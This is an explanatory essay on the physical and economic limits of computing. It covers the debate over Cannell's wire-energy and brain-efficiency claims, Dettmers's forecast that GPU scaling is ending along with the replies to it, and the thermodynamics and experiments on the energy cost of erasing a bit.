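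The largest gap comes from a thicker wire. Ege Erdil, another participant in the dispute, suggested testing Cannell's bound on an actual cable, and a commenter called spxtr did the calculation. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reprints it.

1. Feed 1 watt of signal at 5 GHz into 100 metres of a rigid coaxial cable, in which a tubular conductor surrounds the central wire. By the manufacturer's figures less than a tenth of the power comes out at the far end, and about 0.9 watts turns into heat.
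2. The thermal noise at the far end is kT times the bandwidth. At 370 K, near the top of the cable's rated range, and with a bandwidth of 5 GHz, that is 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ watts.
3. Shannon proved that a channel with bandwidth B, signal power S and noise power N can carry at most B log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second. Here S/N is between 3 and 4 billion, the logarithm is about 32, and the cable can carry about 160 billion bits per second.
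4. Dividing 0.9 watts by 160 billion bits per second gives 5.7 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit. Spread over 100,000 millimetres, this is about 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre.

That is more than 150 times below the low end of Cannell's range. A hundred times more noise would raise it only to 0.07 fJ, and weaker signals would lower it. As the signal power falls towards zero, the heat lost per bit approaches about ten times the Landauer bound for the entire 100 metres, although the data rate also falls towards zero. Cannell's model would count the energy of 100 billion tiles over the same distance. The calculation assumes perfect coding and a receiver that can read extremely fine differences in the signal, as spxtr acknowledged. No such link is sold commercially, but Cannell's range would be a physical limit only if a physical law ruled the link out.

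Replying in the discussion under Byrnes's essay, Cannell said he regretted calling the wire energy "fundamental" and had meant a trade-off between energy and space. Electromagnetic waves in a large cable use much less energy per millimetre, but the cable will not fit between the transistors of a dense chip. Carbon nanotubes might get down to 0.1 fJ per bit per millimetre but would be much slower than copper. He also pointed out that insulated nerve fibres use around 5 fJ per bit per millimetre, about the same as copper wires on a chip, and he took this agreement between evolution and engineering as a sign of a hard frontier. The agreement is suggestive, but the figure for copper follows from the voltage that transistors need, so it is weak evidence of a frontier for wires in general.

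The tiles seem to come from a misreading. Another commenter under the same essay traced them to Cavin and colleagues, who modelled a processor in which switches are packed as tightly as possible and each one copies its output to about four neighbours. In that setting, one bit energy per tile is a convenient approximation of the energy used in copying. For long wires, Cavin and colleagues used the ordinary capacitance formula, as Byrnes did.

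Better wires would still be hard to build. A chip with low-voltage wires would need either billions of converters to step the voltage up at each transistor, or a new kind of switch. One candidate switch is a microscopic mechanical contact. Thermal noise sets a minimum for charge times voltage, so a moving part that carries the charge of a thousand electrons could respond to a thousandth of the voltage. An IBM group worked on converters made of piezoelectric blocks, which turn voltage into strain and back, but seems to have dropped the project. The US National Science Foundation gave $50 million over ten years to a research centre focused on the problem. Byrnes believes that several of these approaches rest on sound physics, but he doesn't particularly expect any of them to reach commercial chips. He also agrees with Cannell that optical links will not replace most of the wiring on a chip.

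Part of the argument took place in a contest that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, announced in April 2023 as a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. Cannell added to the money, and more than a hundred comments followed. In July, Erdil, spxtr, Byrnes and DaemonicSigil, the pseudonymous author of an essay against Cannell, won $150 each. Gietelink Oldenziel called himself a layman and had rewarded new technical arguments, so the result is not an expert verdict. But the details did change his mind. He wrote in the award announcement that he had gone from "very sympathetic" to "much more skeptical" and that the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

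The argument still describes the wires in present chips well. They lose 10 to 100 fJ per bit per millimetre, and will keep losing about that much while they share a voltage with ordinary transistors. Cannell's figure is therefore reasonable for forecasting the next few generations of GPUs, but because this is a limit of one technology, it doesn't rule out a better wire.

### What a multiplication has to cost

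The figure of 6,500 eV for a multiplication depends on two choices, analog arithmetic and eight bits of precision. DaemonicSigil's essay, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes the first, because no law of physics requires a machine to multiply in analog form. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so a digital multiplier that discards both needs to release no more than 16 × 0.02 eV, or 0.32 eV. DaemonicSigil puts Cannell's figure at about 6,000 eV, nearly 20,000 times as much. Even if the randomness of analog signals were useful to the brain, it would not justify the higher figure, because a machine can take random bits from its warm surroundings and gain a little energy by doing so.

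Cannell called this "nonsense". He argued that it uses the Landauer bound when a working bit needs about 1 eV, and that it leaves out the gates and wires of an actual multiplier. A textbook 8-bit multiplier has around 320 gates, so at 1 eV per gate it would lose about 320 eV, a twentieth of the analog figure. But each gate contains several transistors, and Cannell allows about ten tiles of wire for each transistor. By his accounting, a digital multiplier would use at least as much energy as an analog one, which fits his remark that digital multipliers start to outperform analog ones at around eight bits. His use of tiles is also better justified here than for long wires, because the wiring inside a multiplier is short and dense, the kind that Cavin and colleagues had in mind.

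Both figures can therefore be correct. A multiplier needs only 0.32 eV if it recovers its signal energy and discards no information before its last step, so that every earlier step is reversible. One built from ordinary gates needs about a thousand times more, even without counting its wires, and at least 20,000 times more by Cannell's accounting.

The assumption of eight bits is shakier. Cannell bases it on deep learning, where networks seem to need five to eight bits per stored weight to learn, and on measurements from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, that put the average synapse at around five bits. Five bits would take only about 1,000 carriers and 100 eV, a sixty-fourth of the energy needed for eight. He argues that most synapses may well be less precise than eight bits, but that the few precise ones use so much more energy that they dominate the average. If so, the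 floor depends heavily on how many precise synapses there are. In his favour, the number of ions that cross the membrane in a typical synaptic signal is close to the number his model predicts for eight bits.

### How far the brain is from its limits

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, consulted two physicists in 2020 for a study of how much computing power it would take to match the brain. The Landauer bound limits a brain running on 20 watts to erasing about 10²² bits per second. Both physicists accepted this as a reasonable ceiling but expected the brain's actual rate to be far lower.

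David Wolpert, whose work on how much energy computation requires underlies one of the four views in this debate, said that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre, and he expected this to be very far from the theoretical limit (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020*, 2020). He had found that ribosomes, which assemble proteins, come within about two orders of magnitude of the Landauer bound. He expected neurons to be much worse, but said that he did not know. He also thought it reasonable to presume that evolution had strongly favoured saving energy in the brain, because the brain uses so much of the body's supply, and this lends Cannell some support.

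Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, gave more specific reasons in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020). Most of the entropy that the brain produces comes from keeping cells alive, not from computing. The nerves that make a leg kick use far more energy than the Landauer bound requires for such a short message, apparently because a large and complicated nerve needs redundancy. Some biological systems use billions of molecules to send roughly five bits. Human engineers have come close to the bound only in special-purpose laboratory devices, and Riedel thought it was a fair guess that evolution had not solved the problem either.

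These doubts conflict with Cannell's conclusion less than they seem to, because he uses a different floor. The table uses his figures of 10 watts and 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second.

| Energy per synaptic operation | eV |
|---|---|
| What the brain uses | 600,000 |
| Cannell's minimum for the wiring | 6,000 to 60,000 |
| Cannell's minimum for an 8-bit analog multiplication | 6,500 |
| DaemonicSigil's minimum for an 8-bit digital multiplication | below 0.32 |
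| Landauer bound, one bit | 0.018 |

The brain's energy use is ten to fifty times Cannell's two minimums combined, about two million times DaemonicSigil's minimum, and more than thirty million times the minimum based on the energy of erasing one bit. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million fits the lower minimums, and so do the doubts raised by Wolpert and Riedel.

Riedel's point about cell maintenance affects Cannell's own comparison. If much of the 10 watts goes on keeping cells alive, the energy used for computing is closer to Cannell's floor than the table suggests, but a machine without living cells could still save the maintenance energy. The floor is also uncertain, because its wiring component comes from the tile model and its multiplication component from a guess about what synapses do. According to the notes of Wolpert's conversation, scientists are "basically clueless" about how the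 brain computes. Until they know what a synapse has to do, nobody can say with confidence how little energy it would need.

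## The case that data movement and cost bind before physics does

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that AI was about to run out of affordable hardware improvements. He based this on the distance data has to travel inside a computer and the cost of buying more chips, not on the Landauer bound. He concluded that scaling, or improving AI by training bigger models with more data and more chips, had one or perhaps two years left.

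### Why memory falls behind arithmetic

Dettmers argues that a useful computation has to bring data together from distant places and then combine it. Smaller transistors make combining data very efficient, but they help much less with moving it, because it still has to cross the chip. As evidence, he cites the cache, the memory on a processor that holds data it will soon need. All three levels of cache are made with the same technology, but the larger levels are slower because they lie further from the arithmetic circuits.

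A larger memory takes more energy per bit to read because the bits travel farther. If a memory is a flat square, one that holds 100 times as many bits is ten times as wide, so the average bit travels ten times as far and reading the whole memory once takes about 1,000 times the energy. The energy needed to send a bit along a wire grows in proportion to the wire's length. The delay along a plain wire grows with the square of the length, but chip designers insert amplifiers that bring it close to proportional. Dettmers's claim that the cost of movement grows with the square of the distance is therefore too simple.

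As a rough estimate, an 8-bit multiplication would take about 64 fJ if each of the multiplier's 320 or so gates switched one signal at the CMOS roadmap's floor of 0.2 fJ. Moving an 8-bit number one millimetre takes 80 to 800 fJ, because present wires lose 10 to 100 fJ per bit per millimetre. The table applies that rate to round-number distances for three kinds of storage: registers (which sit beside the arithmetic circuits), memory elsewhere on the chip, and memory on separate chips.

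| Step, for one 8-bit number | Energy (fJ) |
|---|---|
| Multiplying it | 64 |
| Moving it 0.1 mm, from a register | 8 to 80 |
| Moving it 5 mm, from on-chip memory | 400 to 4,000 |
| Moving it 40 mm, from off-chip memory | 3,200 to 32,000 |

Moving a number over the wires from off-chip memory takes 50 to 500 times as much energy as multiplying it, even without counting the energy of reading the memory cell.

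The supercomputer Frontier performed 52 billion 64-bit floating-point operations per joule, or about 19 picojoules (19,000 fJ) per operation, including the energy used by its memory. At the same wire rates, that much energy would move a single 64-bit number between 3 and 30 millimetres. Frontier could not have fetched a new number from off-chip memory for every operation, so it must have reused each fetched number many times.

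Dettmers concludes that arithmetic is no longer what limits a chip. Almost all the silicon now goes to memory. He writes that an engineer could easily design a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations per second, but no memory could supply data fast enough for it to carry out most of them.

### Gains that work once

Engineers reduce the cost of fetching mainly by fetching less often and by fetching fewer bits.

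Batching, which means processing many users' requests together, does the first. A language model stores what it has learned as billions of numbers called weights. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the chip fetches each weight it needs and uses it for a single multiplication and addition. If 100 users are waiting, the chip can use each fetched weight for all of them. This cuts the fetching energy per multiplication from 3,200–32,000 fJ to 32–320 fJ, and the total for fetching and multiplying by a factor of roughly 30 to 80. Another hundredfold increase in users would reduce the total by a factor of less than six, because the multiplication still takes 64 fJ.

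Even with batching, a model must keep separate intermediate results for each user's text, known as the key-value cache. Dettmers considers moving these caches efficiently one of the most important problems in AI infrastructure. He also points out that the most efficient installations need many GPUs and many simultaneous users to keep them busy, so a small company cannot easily get the same savings.

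Lower precision reduces the amount of data to be moved. Going from 32 bits per number to 16, then 8, then 4 cuts the data to an eighth and shrinks the multiplier circuits even more. But a number needs at least one bit, so only two more halvings are possible after 4, and Dettmers doubts that even those would be worthwhile. His research compared ways of storing a model's weights in a few bits, and he says that NVIDIA built the findings into its Blackwell chips. In his view, any further change would save memory but slow computation, or the reverse.

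He applies the same reasoning to the whole recent history of GPUs. By his estimate, their performance per unit of cost peaked around 2018, and later gains came from features that each help once:

- 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic
- Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one go
- high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips beside the processor to shorten the trip
- hardware that moves blocks of data while the arithmetic continues

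He expects some further help from faster memory and better ways of packaging several chips together. He thinks improvements to whole racks of GPUs will run out in 2026 or 2027.

The argument about precision is strong because anyone can count how many more times precision can be halved. The general claim, that one-off improvements have run out, is weaker. The essay gives no price data for the 2018 peak, and a series of one-off improvements looks exactly like steady progress until it ends. To show that it has ended, Dettmers would need a reason why nobody will find another improvement, and his reason is mostly that the field has already tried the good ideas.

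### How a stalled chip becomes a deadline

The forecast also depends on the claim that steady improvement requires exponentially growing resources. Suppose each noticeable step in a model's ability takes ten times as much computing as the last. If chips also provide ten times as much computing per dollar at each step, the cost stays the same. If they provide only twice as much, the cost grows fivefold at each step, and a training run that cost $1 billion costs $125 billion three steps later.

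Dettmers thinks AI has moved from the first situation to something like the second. "We have maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left," he wrote, because further improvements become "physically infeasible". But his reason is financial, since no law of physics forbids a $125 billion computer. Vladimir Nesov, who writes online about the economics of AI training, makes a similar point without calling the limit physical. He expects that once a single training system costs around $100 billion, further growth will have to wait for the slower improvement of chips, unless reliable AI agents arrive first and change the economics.

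Dettmers denies that a superintelligent AI could escape these limits by redesigning its own hardware and software. He argues that it could not speed up the development, testing and manufacture of new memory chips, and that it would find little to improve in the transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models, because that design is already "close to physically optimal". He reasons that a transformer does the two necessary jobs in about the simplest way, with one kind of layer for local computation and another, called attention, for pooling information from elsewhere in the text. This makes the transformer a sensible design for present hardware, but it is far from proving that no better one exists.

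His comparison with biology is weaker still. He argues that human brains have reached an energy limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support bigger brains in both herself and her baby, and that digital computers are close to the same sort of limit. But digestion does not limit a data centre's energy supply, and its owner can increase that supply by buying a second power line.

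### Fu's reply: most of the arithmetic is idle

Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the AI cloud company Together AI, replied within days in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He writes kernels, the low-level programs that tell a GPU how to carry out each calculation. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that hardware imposes constraints but thinks AI is nowhere near them. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and inference, which means running a finished model, often uses less than 10%.

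The 20% figure is consistent with the training speed Meta reported. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models, it reported 390 trillion operations per second per GPU for the largest, in a passage that Nesov quotes. It trained that model in 8-bit arithmetic on 32,000 GPUs. NVIDIA's H100, the standard chip of the time, peaks at about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so utilisation was just under 20%.

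The same rate would be 39% of the H100's 16-bit peak, which is half as high. Utilisation can therefore fall just because a manufacturer adds arithmetic capacity that the rest of the machine can't keep supplied with data, which is Dettmers's complaint. He and Fu are largely describing the same idle circuits, but Fu thinks better software could recover the missing performance, while Dettmers thinks it was never really available. Who is right depends on why the circuits are idle. Better kernels can overlap fetching with arithmetic and avoid needless trips to memory, but they can't make one fetch of a weight serve more users than are waiting for it.

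The headroom Fu describes is also limited to at most a factor of five for a training run at 20% utilization and a factor of twenty for an inference service at 5%. Larger gains require changing the model as well. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, a chip analyst, argues that designing the model, kernels and silicon together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one, which would take nearly seven doublings. As a drawback, he notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, shaped its model around one generation of NVIDIA chips, and that the model runs poorly on Google's chips.

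Fu also argues that the models people were using in December 2025 had been trained on older hardware, and that clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had hardly begun to contribute. If so, the unimpressive progress that Dettmers saw in 2025 was weak evidence of what the latest chips could do. This prediction could be tested the following year.

When the two debated in January 2026, in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), they agreed that AI is useful and that its impact comes from how widely people adopt it. Dettmers wrote that same month that AI agents should produce more than 90% of all code and text.

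### The forecast after one year

The best evidence on scaling is OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, which its chief scientist published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. Lower values of both mean better prediction.

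The record of pretraining loss covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training data. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

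Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might mark the start of a plateau, but two months later OpenAI's progress in pretraining sped up. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka concluded from this that pretraining had not plateaued (*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). Dettmers's suggestion was wrong, at least for OpenAI.

The deadline is harder to judge, because Dettmers allowed one or two years and the second year ends in December 2027. OpenAI's chart also plots loss against time, not money. If the company spent many times more on each new model, Dettmers's own theory predicts falling loss until the budget runs out.

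Another possible explanation is specific to OpenAI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong comment, argues that the company failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. The commenter treats this as the default hypothesis but doesn't claim to have proved it. If it is right, the steep part of the line shows OpenAI catching up and will not last. It would still support Fu's case, because it would mean that OpenAI's earlier models were worse than its hardware allowed.

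The evidence from broader measures is mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the sharp break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two general capability indices. METR has suggested that this gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

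Models can also improve a great deal with no change in pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Pretraining loss does not measure that stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Models could therefore keep improving even if pretraining gains ended.

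Better data can also reduce the need for expensive chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's best public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The tests were tiny by commercial standards. The smaller gain from design fits Dettmers's view that little is left to find in architecture, but his forecast treats better chips as the main thing that kept scaling affordable, and in these experiments a large saving came from data.

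None of this tests what Dettmers said about GPUs. New chips appeared and existing ones improved in 2026. In October, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined Huawei's Ascend 950PR and judged that Amazon's Trainium, which it already rated highly for inference, was also good for training. A new chip would be evidence against his claim only if it did more useful work per dollar at the same numerical precision. A higher peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic alone wouldn't be enough, because he had already accounted for that feature.

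### A limit of technology and money

The energy needed to move data is a limit of one technology, like Cannell's figure for wires, and the deadline for scaling is a financial limit, although Dettmers calls both physical. Moving one bit 20 millimetres across a chip currently uses 70 million to 700 million times the Landauer bound, so thermodynamics leaves room for far more efficient technology.

The room for improvement above the Landauer bound helps only if someone can build a machine that uses it. A company planning its next training run has to choose among chips that factories can deliver, and none of those have switches that work at much lower voltages. If ordinary chips improve slowly for ten years while each new model needs ten times the computing of the last, the budget will stop growth during those ten years, however far away the Landauer bound is.

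Spending can push back limits of this kind. SemiAnalysis reported in November 2026 that construction of the American data centres planned for 2027 was "largely locked in", which takes the expansion to the end of the period Dettmers allowed. It considered 2028 less certain, and named a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas as the biggest risk.

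## The case that speed and accuracy raise the cost of erasing a bit

Yudkowsky, Cannell and Dettmers disagree about how much computers can improve before they reach the Landauer bound. Wolpert and colleagues think the bound is the wrong baseline, and call it "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers". A device reaches the bound of kT ln 2 per erased bit only if it works infinitely slowly and its designer can choose any physical process to suit the data. Real computers have to finish on time, and they repeat the same process every clock cycle. These constraints add entropy production, so the minimum energy a real computer needs to erase a bit is higher than the Landauer bound.

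The tools for calculating how much more energy erasure takes come from stochastic thermodynamics, the theory of heat, work and entropy in small, fluctuating systems far from equilibrium. Physicists developed most of it in roughly the past twenty years. The theory also shows that the Landauer bound can be zero even when a circuit gives off heat. A circuit that handles a steady stream of similar inputs ends each cycle with the same entropy it started with, so the bound for the whole cycle is zero and all the heat comes from entropy production.

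### A reset fitted to the wrong data

Some of the extra energy is used because a device receives different data from what its designer expected. Suppose a memory can raise the energy of its 1 state, and its bits are 0 nine times in ten. The reset that uses the least energy begins by raising the 1 state by 2.2 kT. By the exponential law, a state that much higher is occupied one-ninth as often in equilibrium, which matches the bits' actual odds, so they start in equilibrium. Raising the state takes 2.2 kT if the bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0, or 0.22 kT on average. The device then keeps raising the state very slowly while the remaining 1s leak over to 0, which takes another 0.11 kT. The total of 0.33 kT is the Landauer bound for bits with those odds.

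If the same device receives fair coin flips, half the bits are 1 and the first step takes 1.1 kT on average. The surplus 1s then drop to 0 and turn their energy into heat. The whole reset takes 1.2 kT, against 0.69 kT for one designed for fair bits. Wolpert and colleagues call this kind of waste the mismatch cost. In units of kT it is

D(p₀‖q₀) − D(p₁‖q₁),

where p₀ stands for the odds of the actual inputs, q₀ for the odds at which the device produces the least entropy, and p₁ and q₁ for the odds of the corresponding outputs. D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q) measures how far apart two sets of odds are. A reset sends every input to 0, so the output term vanishes and the mismatch cost here is 0.51 kT. It can never be negative, because no process makes two sets of odds easier to tell apart.

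Better design cannot eliminate the mismatch cost of a clocked processor. The processor runs the same physical process at every tick, but the probabilities of its bits' values change during the calculation, and one process can suit only one set of probabilities. The exception is a machine whose statistics have settled into a repeating pattern. Wolpert and colleagues describe a very simple machine that reads a string of a's and b's and checks that no more than two b's come in a row. Its mismatch cost varies from letter to letter in a complicated way that nobody has yet explained.

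A similar loss occurs when a machine erases related bits separately. Suppose two bits always match. Together they hold only one bit of entropy, so a device that handled both could erase the pair using kT ln 2 of energy. Two separate erasers use 2 kT ln 2 even if each is perfectly efficient, so half the energy is wasted.

In the examples above, these effects add less than 1 kT per bit to the energy dissipated. The final logic signal in the CMOS roadmap is 48,000 kT, so mismatch accounts for almost none of the gap between present chips and the Landauer bound. It would matter for a machine that had closed most of that gap.

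### How to erase a bit slowly, and what haste adds

The standard model of a memory is Landauer's particle in a double well, a valley with two dips. The erasure method that uses the least energy has five steps.

1. The particle starts in one of the two wells, and a barrier many kT high keeps it there.
2. The operator lowers the barrier. The particle begins to wander, and soon it is equally likely to be on either side, whichever bit it stored.
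3. The operator slowly raises the floor of the 1 well. The particle keeps jumping back and forth but spends less and less time there.
4. With the 1 well high and almost certainly empty, the operator puts the barrier back.
5. The operator lowers the floor of the 1 well to its original level. There is almost never anything in it, so this step takes and returns almost no energy.

The operator does work only in step 3, and only while the particle is in the rising well. When that well is at height E, the particle is in it with probability 1/(1 + e^(E/kT)). Integrating this probability from E = 0 to infinity gives an average work of exactly kT ln 2.

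Doing it faster takes more work because the particle has to push through its surroundings. The drag on a bead in water is γv, where v is its speed and γ its friction coefficient. Moving the bead a distance L in a time τ therefore takes a force of γL/τ and work of γL²/τ, so twice the time means half the loss. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, give the least total work for particles with strong friction as

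W = kT (ln 2 + B/τ),

where B is roughly the time the particle would take to diffuse from one well to the other. For a bead two micrometres across in water, with wells one micrometre apart, B is about 5 seconds. The slowness belongs to the bead and not to erasure in general. A bead a hundred times smaller, in wells a hundred times closer together, would have a B of about 5 microseconds.

The proof of this formula comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of changing one distribution into another with the least movement. The minimum depends on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. *Realizing Information Erasure in Finite Time* (2018) uses optimal transport to improve the erasure of a bit stored by a bead in an optical trap, a focused laser beam that holds small objects. The formula assumes that the particle ends in equilibrium. If the operator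 can leave it out of equilibrium, B can fall to a quarter of its value when the erasure is fast.

Wolpert and colleagues cite a similar speed limit for a bit that jumps between separate states. Resetting a random bit produces entropy of at least k/(2A), where A is the average number of jumps the bit makes during the reset. The minimum is 0.01k with fifty jumps and 0.1k with five. A shorter reset allows fewer jumps, which raises the minimum, unless the bit jumps more often.

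### What the experiments measured

Eric Lutz, Sergio Ciliberto and their colleagues first measured the heat of a single erasure in 2012, using a glass bead in water. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) give the full details in *Information and thermodynamics*. A laser switched between two points about a micrometre apart 10,000 times a second, creating two wells that could hold the bead. At full power, the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to cross it by chance. The group dimmed the laser over one second, which cut the barrier to 2.2 kT and the crossing time to about 10 seconds. They then moved the water cell so that the flow pushed the bead towards the well representing 0, stopped the flow, and brought the laser back to full power.

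A fast camera tracked the bead, and the group worked out the heat from the drag force and the bead's movement. They averaged each setting over a few hundred runs. Johnston (2012), in *Wiping data will cost you energy*, reports that the heat approached Landauer's figure as the erasures lengthened from about 5 to 40 seconds. Bérut and colleagues did not measure the heat from changing the barrier. They put it, from simulations, at about a tenth of the Landauer bound. (The paper also prints this as 0.7 kT, apparently a slip for 0.07 kT.)

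The bead ended in the right well at most 95% of the time, because the group stopped the push while the barrier was still low and the bead could slip back. An erasure that works 95% of the time has a minimum of 0.49 kT, below the kT ln 2 for a perfect erasure, so the result was a less exact test than it might seem. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) describes the earlier experiment as a partial erasure. The 2014 experiment held a particle in a virtual valley, where electronics tracked the particle and applied the force a real valley would exert. It confirmed that halving the number of possible states takes at least kT ln 2 of work.

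Later, much faster experiments replace the bead with a cantilever, a tiny flexible beam whose tip bends one way for 0 and the other for 1. *Information and thermodynamics: fast and precise approach to Landauer's bound* (2021) reports coming within 1% of the bound in as little as 100 milliseconds. Barros and colleagues shortened the erasure to around a millisecond. Their cantilever swings about 1,090 times a second, and a feedback circuit gives it two wells about 10 nanometres apart with a 12.5 kT barrier between them. For slow erasures, the work follows the formula above with B at about 3.9 milliseconds, so an 18-millisecond erasure takes roughly 0.9 kT.

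The formula fails for erasures faster than about 2 milliseconds, the time the cantilever takes to settle, because heat has no time to escape into the air. Squeezing the cantilever's motion into half the space then doubles its temperature, so the minimum work rises from kT ln 2 to kT, plus a term that still grows as 1/τ. *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes* (2021) attributes the extra work mostly to drag in memories with strong friction, and to the memory heating itself in those with weak friction. Repeated erasures increase this heating if the memory cannot cool down between them.

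The simple sequence of steps also becomes unreliable at these speeds. Barros and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on a simulation of the cantilever to find better sequences. They scored each sequence by adding its failure rate to a hundredth of the work it took. When erasure had to finish within a single swing, the learned sequence took a quarter of the work of the simple one. Its failure rate stayed between one in a thousand and one in a hundred at speeds where the simple one failed completely. They cannot prove that the learned sequences are the best possible, so the minimum work needed at high speed may be lower still.

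### Time, cost and error

Van Vu and Saito (2024), in *Time-Cost-Error Trade-Off Relation in Thermodynamics*, combine speed and accuracy in one inequality:

τCε ≥ 1 − η.

Here τ is the duration. The error ε is −1/ln p, where p is the probability that the bit is still in the wrong state at the end, so ε reaches zero only when p does. The ratio of the final error to the initial one is η. The cost C is the average over time of the highest rate at which the bit can leave the wrong state, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with the entropy produced per jump. C is therefore a rate, not an energy. When the entropy per jump is small, the factor is about √(2σ), where σ is that entropy in units of k.

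The inequality is easier to read in the form

p(τ) ≥ p(0) e^(−τC).

A perfect erasure would need infinite time τ or infinite cost C. Erasing a random bit with only one error in 10¹⁷ requires τC to be at least 38. If the bit leaves the wrong state at most once per nanosecond on average, the erasure takes at least 38 nanoseconds however much energy is used, and each further tenfold cut in errors adds 2.3 nanoseconds. Van Vu and Saito checked the relation on a simulated two-state bit with randomly chosen schedules. Schedules that steadily increased the energy gap between the states could reach the limit.

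Under this relation, a reliable erasure can still take little energy. Suppose the operator raises the energy of the wrong state gradually, so that there are eight jumps back into it for every ten jumps out. The probability of error then falls at a fifth of its maximum rate, and reaching one in 10¹⁷ takes about 190 average waiting times instead of 38. The total work is 0.80 kT, only 0.11 kT above the Landauer bound. The wrong state ends up 39 kT above the right one, but the work stays small because the bit is almost never in the wrong state by the time its energy is that high.

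### Whether a reliable erasure has to cost 1 eV

Cannell argues that if a bit sits in an energy well 39 kT (1 eV) deep, getting it out takes that much energy. In his view, lowering the barrier does not help, because the mechanism that lowers it is made of particles in equally deep wells. DaemonicSigil, citing Frank, replies that a machine can recover most of that energy. The barrier needs to be high only while the bit's value matters, and it falls and rises the same way every cycle whatever that value is, so its movement creates no new information to erase.

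Cannell also objected that kT ln 2 is an average over many erasures, whereas a computer needs every erasure to succeed. But the average is of the heat, not the chance of success. In the schedule above, the heat varies between erasures and averages 0.80 kT, while only one erasure in 10¹⁷ fails.

The experiments support DaemonicSigil on the principle. The bead's barrier was over 8 kT and the cantilever's was 12.5 kT, yet slow erasures released only around 0.7 kT of heat in both. But the experiments are far from a practical device. Their error rates ranged from one in twenty to somewhat below one in a thousand, so nobody has tested the claim anywhere near one in 10¹⁷. The control equipment also used far more energy than it saved. Even dimmed to 15 milliwatts, the bead's laser emitted 0.6 joules in 40 seconds, about 10²⁰ times the heat released by the erasure.

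Frank, whom both sides quote, has since explained that his figure of about 1 eV per operation was for conventional designs that throw away the signal energy. He accepts that better ways of erasing exist in theory but says they generally take longer and that most studies of them leave out the energy needed to run the controls.

*Balancing Error and Dissipation in Computing* (Riechers, Boyd and colleagues, 2020) shows why Cannell's figure nevertheless fits a very large class of machines. The paper considers time-symmetric driving, in which control signals look the same when run backwards, such as a voltage that rises and later falls in the same way.

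1. The microscopic laws of motion work equally well in both directions. A process that releases heat Q is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as the same process in reverse under reversed controls.
2. If the driving is time-symmetric, the reversed controls are the same as the original ones. The reverse process is then simply one of the errors that the operation can make.
3. A reset must almost always turn 1 into 0, and may turn 0 into 1 with a probability of at most ε. The work for turning a 1 into a 0 is therefore at least kT ln(1/ε).

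Resetting a bit that is already 0 takes no energy, so the average for a random bit is half the energy needed to reset a 1, or ½ kT ln(1/ε). The Landauer bound does not depend on how reliable the erasure is, but this minimum grows without limit as errors become rarer. Almost all of this energy is dissipated and cannot be recovered.

| Erasing a random bit with one error in 10¹⁷ | kT | eV |
|---|---|---|
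| Landauer bound | 0.69 | 0.018 |
| Slow asymmetric schedule, about 190 waiting times | 0.80 | 0.021 |
| Time-symmetric minimum, averaged over 0s and 1s | 20 | 0.51 |
| Time-symmetric minimum when the bit is 1 | 39 | 1.0 |
| Cannell's figure for a conventional machine | 39 | 1.0 |

Cannell's number is thus correct for a time-symmetric machine whenever the bit has to change, but it is double the average energy per erasure. He is wrong to treat it as the energy that reliable erasure requires in general. Like the figure for wires, it applies to only one class of technology, though that class is much broader than CMOS.

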